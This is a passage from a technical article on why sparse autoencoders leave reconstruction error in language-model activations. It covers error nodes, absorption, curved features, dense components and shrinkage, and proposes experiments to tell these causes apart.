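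Most of the ablation's damage evidently passed through these latents, but the recovery doesn't show what the error nodes contained. The restored values come from a run in which the model had already computed whether the subject was plural, so restoring them supplies that information at layer 18 regardless of how the ablation caused the damage.

The errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and ablating only those reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Ablating errors in shorter runs of layers before layer 10 usually left it above 0.8. Ablating errors over eight layers also did more harm than ablating latents over the same layers, even when the latents had a larger estimated effect. The team are cautious about this comparison because models often compensate for ablated parts and a few latents are not equivalent to a whole error vector.

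Removing the error at many layers in a row can also make small errors look important. If each reconstruction keeps 90% of a feature's strength and nothing later restores it, 43% is left after eight layers and 8% after 24. No single error would contain much information, but removing all 24 would nearly erase the feature. This is plausible because Gemma Scope's reconstructed vectors are about 10% too short.

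Some of what the model needs from the errors may not be specific to the individual prompt. In most layers, setting the errors to zero did more harm than setting them to their average, while for latents the choice made little difference. The average error is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about whether a particular subject is plural. In the restoration experiment, however, restoring 100 latents in layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1 even with the errors set to zero, which surprised the team.

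### What the error nodes might contain

The team's preferred explanation was cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds a feature over several layers, with each layer adding part of it. SAEs at the intermediate layers might not capture the unfinished feature, which would then remain in the error. The idea came from the circuit that Marks and colleagues had drawn for this task, in which a chain of error nodes led towards a "plural subject" latent at layer 18.

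The errors might instead contain complete features that the SAEs missed. The team found this less convincing because the error nodes connected strongly to one another but weakly to the latents in the same layers. For missed features to explain this pattern, about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same ones, in a task as common as verb agreement. But these misses wouldn't be independent, because the residual stream carries features from layer to layer and Google DeepMind trained all the SAEs in much the same way. A feature too weak for one SAE to learn is therefore likely to be too weak for the next.

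A third possibility is that the errors contain redundant mechanisms, older and cruder than the main one, that training left behind. The size of the ablation effect is evidence against this, since removing a backup should do little harm while the main mechanism still works.

Cross-layer superposition doesn't fully explain the error, because structure across layers doesn't by itself force an error at any one layer, as Shi and colleagues point out. Suppose layer 15 writes a vector u that is one part of a feature's final direction. Then u is present whenever the feature is, so it is just as sparse, and an SAE at layer 15 could learn a latent for it. The vector would end up in the error only if it were too weak or rare for the SAE to learn a latent for it, or if interference stopped the encoder from reading it. A full explanation therefore also requires a local cause, and interference is one candidate.

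Direct evidence for cross-layer superposition is also limited. The AI Safety Camp team tried to test it with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, but many of the latents never fired and the reconstructions were poor. Shi and colleagues note that earlier crosscoders had latents that were strong across most layers. This would happen if the model built a feature gradually, but also if it formed the feature early and then amplified it.

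Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the agreement task without error nodes. An MLP's output is an exact weighted sum of its neurons, so a circuit of MLP neurons has no reconstruction error. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. They left attention intact and used a different model, but the result suggests that the MLPs' part in agreement isn't inherently diffuse. If SAE errors contain some of it, the likelier reason is how SAEs divide up the activation.

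### Does ablation just disrupt the model?

A commenter on the AI Safety Camp results suggested that removing the errors may make activations unlike anything the model normally processes, so later layers fail regardless of what information the errors contained. The commenter proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part helped, it might simply be keeping the activation within the normal range. The team hadn't run this experiment.

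They replied that patching the errors has an effect of its own. When they patched in the error from a prompt with the other kind of subject, the model shifted towards the verb that fits that prompt. An unfamiliar activation might make the model worse at choosing verbs, but there is no reason to expect it to shift the choice towards that particular verb. An error that was the same on every prompt would have no patching effect. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakened the explanation, though disruption could still account for some of the damage from ablation.

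The errors therefore contain something that differs between singular and plural prompts and that later layers use. Finding information in the error is weaker evidence, as a separate experiment by one member of the team shows. Linear classifiers could read properties such as the truth of a statement about a city from the error, and at first seemed to do so better than from the full activation. With a better training method, the full activation gave the best results. Classifiers would also be able to read such properties from interference error, because it depends on the active features.

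### Predicting errors from earlier components

If errors are part of a computation, earlier parts of the model should help predict them. Engels and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B, where the residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the previous residual stream and the outputs of attention and an MLP. They fitted linear maps from the SAE reconstruction of each component to the error of a layer-20 SAE. The maps explained 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error.

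The nonlinear figure is more interesting because, by definition, a linear map of the layer-20 activation can't predict any of that error. But the earlier SAEs are nonlinear too. If a feature persists across layers, two SAEs may represent it inaccurately in the same circumstances, and the output of one will help predict the error of the other. Shared interference could cause this as easily as shared missing features. The errors do have some structure across layers, though none of these components alone explains more than 10% of the total.

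### Error shares in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses error nodes with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Adding an error node for every layer and token, and freezing the attention patterns, makes the outputs match exactly on a given prompt. An attribution graph then shows how much each active latent affects the others and the predicted token. Error nodes in these graphs have outputs but no inputs.

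The replacement score measures how much of the prediction the graph explains without error nodes. To calculate it, researchers take the absolute strength of every connection and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to one. They then trace the influence on the predicted token backwards until it all ends at either the prompt's tokens or error nodes. The replacement score is the share that ends at the tokens. The completeness score is more lenient because it considers only each node's immediate inputs and measures the share that doesn't come from error nodes.

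Recent scores vary between models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, while Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tested several versions on Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Model and transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, separate transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |
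| 18-layer model, cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | about 0.95 | about 0.8 | about 20% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer with JumpReLU | 0.90 | 0.59 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer with a shared TopK budget | 0.90 | 0.62 | 38% |

The last column is easy to overinterpret because it depends heavily on how many steps a path has. Ameisen and colleagues report typical path lengths of 2.3 steps for their cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for their per-layer transcoders. If errors supply 20% of every node's input in the cross-layer case, about 0.8^2.3, or 60%, of the influence avoids them. If they supply 22% in the per-layer case, about 40% does. These estimates are close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37, so the errors matter about equally at each step, and most of the gap comes from the per-layer transcoders' longer paths.

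The influence scores also don't show that the error carries information. They count positive and negative connections alike, so a completely random error vector would still get a share of the influence. That share doesn't closely follow the size of the error either. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, the JumpReLU transcoder left 32% of the variance unexplained, while one with a fixed number of active latents in every layer left 28%. The JumpReLU transcoder still had a slightly higher replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active latents. Transcoder errors also have an extra source, because a transcoder can detect every feature correctly and still fail to reproduce what the MLP does with them.

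One example from Ameisen and colleagues is more telling than the averages. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the inputs to the latents behind the refusal. The information the model recognised in that text seems to have influenced the refusal largely through the errors. Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised, because the transcoder had seen little text like this in training. Features that the transcoder never learned are a more natural explanation than interference.

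### Missing features or misjudged strengths

Together, the patching results are strong evidence against treating the error as random noise, at least for verb agreement, but much weaker evidence against interference. The encoder mistake they most clearly count against is overestimating feature strengths, which would push the model away from the other prompt's verb. Only one important residual-stream error node in the agreement circuit, at layer 24, had a negative effect. The positive effects are consistent with features that the encoder missed or underestimated, or that the dictionary lacks.

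A little evidence suggests that the reconstruction loses information about more than verb agreement. Zeng and colleagues split their ScopeSAE's error into a part aligned with the model's prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the aligned part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.11 nats, but the size of this gain is hard to interpret because the method has access to the correct next token.

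To narrow down the cause, researchers could refit the strengths of the active latents by least squares, then repeat the patching experiment with the error that remains. If the effect on the verb disappeared, the information had come from inaccurate latent strengths, which mild interference or shrinkage would produce. If the effect persisted, they could search the unused latents for any that match the patched error. A good match would suggest that the encoder had missed a feature the SAE had learned, possibly because of interference. Finding no match would point to a feature the SAE had never learned.

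## Other sources of the same error

An SAE can leave a large reconstruction error even if the model's features don't interfere with each other. Its latents may point in slightly wrong directions, or a feature may need several directions but get only one from the SAE. Part of the activation may be dense, and training may bias the latents' strengths downwards. All four causes probably occur in real SAEs, but they differ a lot in how much error they could explain.

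### Latents that point in the wrong direction

Suppose a single feature is active and the SAE has one latent for it, but the cosine similarity between their directions is c instead of 1. Even at the best possible strength, the latent leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the activation's squared length unexplained. This is 10% for c = 0.95, 19% for 0.9 and 36% for 0.8. An SAE whose latents were typically about 27 degrees off would therefore have an error of about 20% without any interference, unless other latents explained some of the remainder.

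Researchers can measure c in synthetic data but not in a language model. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 synthetic features equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features had a latent with c above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered almost all the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because TopK limits the number of active latents on every input, which makes training less likely to find other solutions.

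Explaining 67% of the variance is only slightly better than what random directions would probably achieve. Suppose we ignore the true features, draw 3,200 new random directions, and rebuild each activation from the 20 with the highest readings, scaled by one common factor. By a rough calculation, this would explain about 63%. Random directions also did well on real data in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An SAE that could choose 16 of 1,024 random directions for each location explained 78% of the variance in one set of embeddings of the Earth's surface, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components.

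With a dictionary like BatchTopK's, the direction of the residual is little help in finding its cause, because the latents don't correspond to features.

Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs test for the same problem in real activations. These are the results for JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active:

| SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% |
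| Decoder directions kept within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points | 79% |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 60% |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 58% |

In the BatchTopK version of the experiment, latents with restricted directions were almost as easy to interpret as fully trained ones, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.90.

But the restriction is fairly loose. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, so training can turn every latent partly towards a feature. The SAE with a fully random decoder did much worse. Learned directions also matter more on some tests than on others. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and co-workers in which an SAE with a random decoder was much worse than trained SAEs at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2 small. So training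 improves the directions, but a good reconstruction isn't evidence that they are close to the model's features.

### Features that SAEs could recover but don't

Some researchers argue from compressed sensing that sparse coding can recover features in superposition. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether trained SAEs actually do this, using 256 random features in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on about 3% of inputs, except for some that could be active only when a parent feature was. The SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths.

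Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under ten combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of features with a parent. None recovered the full dictionary. On average, at most 3.6% of the features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, even though the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Doubling the training time for one combination changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser over the full range of settings, didn't recover the dictionary either.

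In theory, the best sparse solution fails differently. In the simplest case, with one parent feature and one child feature, it has a latent that merges the two. None of Plascencia's SAEs contained such a latent, so theoretical results about the best possible dictionary may be a poor guide to the dictionary that training finds.

However, these SAEs were far from sparse. The share of their latents that was active was 10 to 28 times the share of true features that was active, which works out to between 75 and 123 active latents in 64 dimensions. An SAE with more active latents than dimensions can reconstruct almost any activation, whichever directions its latents point in. Gemma Scope SAEs with 60 active latents in 3,584 dimensions can't do this. Plascencia's result is therefore strong evidence that a small error doesn't require the right dictionary, but weaker evidence about the errors of sparser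 SAEs.

More training may not fix a wrong dictionary, because the right one doesn't always have the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues describe another example from Makelov and co-workers, in which the data come from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with one latent per cluster.

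Wrong directions would also explain why gradient pursuit barely reduced the error in Gemma 2 9B, since a better search can't correct the directions it uses. To distinguish wrong directions from interference, researchers could train two SAEs on the same activations from different random seeds and compare their errors on each token. If both had the right dictionary, their encoders would make nearly the same interference mistakes, and both errors would contain the same dense component. If each SAE had its own wrong directions, the errors would differ, and averaging the two reconstructions would reduce the error, by up to half if the two errors were unrelated. This test would miss mistakes that every SAE makes in the same way.

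Some error of this kind probably exists. After removing the first principal component from the activations, Delisle and Tan found that only 44% to 68% of latents had a match in an SAE trained from another seed. Their threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, so even matching latents could be 45 degrees apart. But the effect on the error may be smaller than these figures suggest. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and co-workers that the latents that recur across seeds account for most of the reconstruction.

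### Absorption

The sparsity penalty causes some wrong dictionaries. In feature absorption, which Chanin and co-workers identified, a latent for a general feature does not fire when a more specific latent can represent that feature too. For example, suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, and "dog" is active only when "animal" is. An SAE can use the sum of the two directions as the decoder direction of its "dog" latent, and "animal" minus "dog" as the encoder direction of its "animal" latent. When both features have strength 1, only the "dog" latent fires and the reconstruction is exact. Using one latent instead of two lowers the penalty.

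Absorption therefore doesn't always cause reconstruction error, but it can when strengths vary. If "animal" has strength 1 and "dog" has strength 1.5, the "dog" latent fires at 1.5 and adds 0.5 too much "animal". This error is 7.7% of the activation's squared length, and it looks just like an overestimate caused by cross-talk, although the two features don't overlap. Finding the best non-negative strengths for the same latents would only halve the error. Unlike interference, it would stay the same if we removed all the other active features.

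In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and co-workers found a latent for words beginning with S that doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead, an effect called absorption. Average absorption rates reached about 35% in some SAEs, but only on a first-letter spelling task, and the rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose by hand. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the reconstruction error comes from absorption.

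### Features with more than one dimension

A model may represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so that Monday is next to both Sunday and Tuesday. Researchers have found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A single direction can't describe a circle, because a circle spans two dimensions.

Suppose an SAE has N latents pointing at evenly spaced places around a circle of radius 1, and only the nearest one fires. No point is more than 180/N degrees from a latent, so the largest error has length sin(180°/N):

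| Latents | Largest error, as a share of the radius | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 18% |
| 8 | 38% | 5% |
| 16 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 10% | 0.3% |

Halving the largest error takes about twice as many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Suppose a feature of strength t can point anywhere in a space of D dimensions, and the SAE may use k latents for it. When k is less than D, keeping every error below ε takes at least

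C · (t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

latents, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For the circle, D = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1. For a seven-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 6, and halving the error takes 64 times as many latents.

The problem disappears if the SAE can use enough latents at once. Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point on the circle exactly when up to two of them can fire. But a sparsity penalty discourages this solution. A point halfway between two axes needs two latents at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it needs a strength of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under an L1 penalty, an SAE with the axis solution and a spare latent can always lower its loss by turning that latent towards a point between the axes. A penalty on the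 number of active latents creates a similar incentive, because the axis solution needs two latents for such a point instead of one.

The error from covering a circle this way is almost entirely nonlinear. With eight latents, a linear map of the activation could predict only about 5% of it. Nonlinear error is therefore not specific to interference, since it can arise when only one feature is active.

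Curvature slows the fall in error but doesn't by itself create a permanent floor. The error on the circle goes to zero as N grows, and Shi and colleagues make the same point about curved features in general. So curvature is a poor explanation for the nonlinear error in the middle layers of Gemma 2, which stays about the same as the dictionary grows. Curvature could explain this only if SAEs stopped adding latents to their curved features well before the error became small.

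Curved features can also cause the opposite problem by taking too many latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size. If β is less than α, common features take most of the new latents, and an SAE with N latents discovers only about N^((1+β)/(1+α)) features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. The features it missed would end up in the reconstruction error.

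Whether real SAEs have this problem depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the origin, in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, so new latents kept reducing the loss slightly. When the distance varied, as it would for a feature that can be stronger or weaker, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably because the SAEs had found the axis solution. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument that real SAEs don't have the problem, because real features seem to vary in strength.

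They don't settle the question. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents fire, but this looks like a mistake. The frequencies scaled as rank to a power between −0.57 and −0.74, which would make α negative in their formula. They also searched Gemma 2 2B for the near-duplicate latents that SAEs would need to cover a feature very finely, and found few that were active.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that covering happens in that model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes SAEs that represent a curved feature with a compact group of latents from those that spread it across many overlapping latents. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, five types of SAE all needed far more latents to explain a curved feature than the feature had dimensions. It is also uncertain whether the circles are single features, because Prieto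 and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, one for each month.

If covering causes much of the error, the error in the plane of a known circle should be small where a latent points straight at the activation and largest midway between two latents. It should also fall sharply if the SAE can use one more latent. Interference wouldn't produce this regular pattern, because interference depends on which other features are active.

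Another test is to let each SAE latent represent a whole subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi did this on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using the same amount of training data for every SAE. Their method had an average absorption rate of 4.6%, compared with 11.4% for a TopK SAE, but explained slightly less of the variance (98.9% compared with 99.3%). So at least in this layer, allowing multi-dimensional features reduced absorption but not reconstruction error.

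### Dense components and massive activations

If a dense component lies in only a few dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct it, but may use up latents that other features need.

Massive activations are the clearest case. In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, they put 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained there explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. SAEs often reconstruct the component by adding up dozens of latents that point only partly along it, so the parts of those latents that point in other directions have to cancel. On tokens with massive activations in Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the component.

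A large component also adds cross-talk to every reading. In Gemma 2 2B, where this component holds 78% of the variance, it would roughly double the typical cross-talk on a latent pointing in a random direction. An encoder can avoid this fairly easily, because making its readout directions perpendicular to one fixed direction has almost no downside.

Delisle and Tan tested how much error the dominant direction causes by removing that component before training and adding it back exactly to the reconstruction. The error in the rest of the activation fell by 34% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Ordinary SAEs with 64 active latents had left 12% to 33% of the variance in the rest of the activation unexplained, so in most models a single dominant direction accounts for very little of that error.

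Their measurements of released SAEs also suggest that the 16% nonlinear error in Gemma 2 9B needs only a small correction for the dominant component. For Gemma Scope, the error outside the component is typically 2% to 5% larger than the total error, so 16% would rise to about 17%, not 53%. The correction is much larger for some newer SAEs. It typically doubles the error for Gemma Scope 2 and multiplies it by about 99 for Qwen Scope, unless researchers leave out the tokens with extremely large activations in Qwen Scope's case.

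A dense component that spans thousands of dimensions is a more serious alternative explanation to interference, because no short list of latents can reproduce it. The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B has a floor at 18.6% of the variance. Suppose a dense component makes up that 18.6%. An SAE that had learned every feature and made no encoder mistakes would then leave exactly this component as its error. If the component shared its directions evenly with the features, a linear map could predict only 18.6% of it, and the rest would appear as a nonlinear error of about 15% of the total variance, compared with the measured figure of about 16%.

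The agreement is suggestive, but it is only one number, and the floor comes from a long extrapolation. Features too rare for any SAE to learn could produce the same result, as could interference if enough features were active at once. Comparing the size of the error across inputs would help separate these explanations. A dense component of constant size would make up the largest share of the activation when few features are active, which is when interference should be smallest.

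Dense latents aren't evidence for a diffuse component, because the structure behind them seems to fit in a few dimensions.

### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes every latent too weak. If a single feature has strength t, the SAE chooses the latent's strength z to minimise

(t − z)² + λz

which gives z = t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9, an error of 1% of its squared length. A feature of strength 0.2 comes out at 0.1, an error of 25%, and anything weaker than 0.1 disappears. This is called shrinkage, and it requires neither overlap nor a second active feature.

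TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this penalty, but Gemma Scope's reconstructions are still about 10% shorter than the activations. Uniform shrinkage of 10% would produce an error of only 1% of the squared length, far less than these SAEs leave. The shortfall may not even be a bias. The best reconstruction from a given set of latents is perpendicular to its error, so by Pythagoras

‖x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖x − x̂‖²

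If the squared error is 19% of the activation's squared length, the best reconstruction is 10% shorter than the activation. Any SAE that leaves a substantial error should therefore produce somewhat shortened reconstructions, whatever causes the error.

Shrinkage can also explain only a limited part of the error because Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the linear error and the activation. Only about a quarter of the linear error's squared length therefore lies along the activation. In an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors are equal, that is about an eighth of the total error. This is an upper estimate for uniform shrinkage, since even a perfectly fitted reconstruction has an error that lies partly along the activation.

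Uniform shrinkage is easy to tell from interference, because multiplying every strength by one number removes it completely. Under the random-direction model, with 60 active features in Gemma 2 2B, the same correction removes only about a tenth of the interference error. Shrinkage that affects weak features more than strong ones is harder to identify, but refitting the active latents by least squares would remove it from every feature that still fires. Refitting would also remove interference in the strengths of those features, so researchers would need to apply the single scaling factor first.

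### What would weaken the superposition hypothesis

The SAE's own faults have little bearing on whether the model uses superposition. Absorption can occur with two perpendicular features in two dimensions, shrinkage can occur with a single feature, and an SAE can learn the wrong directions whether or not the right ones overlap. However, these faults make a small residual poor evidence that activations are sparse sums of features, which weakens one argument for superposition.

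Multi-dimensional features fit the hypothesis if each feature occupies a subspace instead of a line and the subspaces overlap. In Dalili and Mahdavi's version, interference from the other active features adds to the error from covering each subspace, so the same residual can contain both.

A dense component in a few dimensions is also compatible with superposition, because the other features can overlap in the remaining dimensions. A diffuse component is harder to reconcile with superposition, which works only if the total noise on each reading stays small. At 18.6% of the variance, the component would raise the typical cross-talk by only about 11%, which a model could probably tolerate. The component would still contradict the stronger claim that activations consist entirely of sparse features.

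The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if a diffuse component carried most of the information that later layers use. It would also be weakened if a dictionary of at most d perpendicular directions explained both the activations and the model's behaviour as well as a larger dictionary of overlapping directions with the same number of active latents. A large reconstruction error does not establish either condition.
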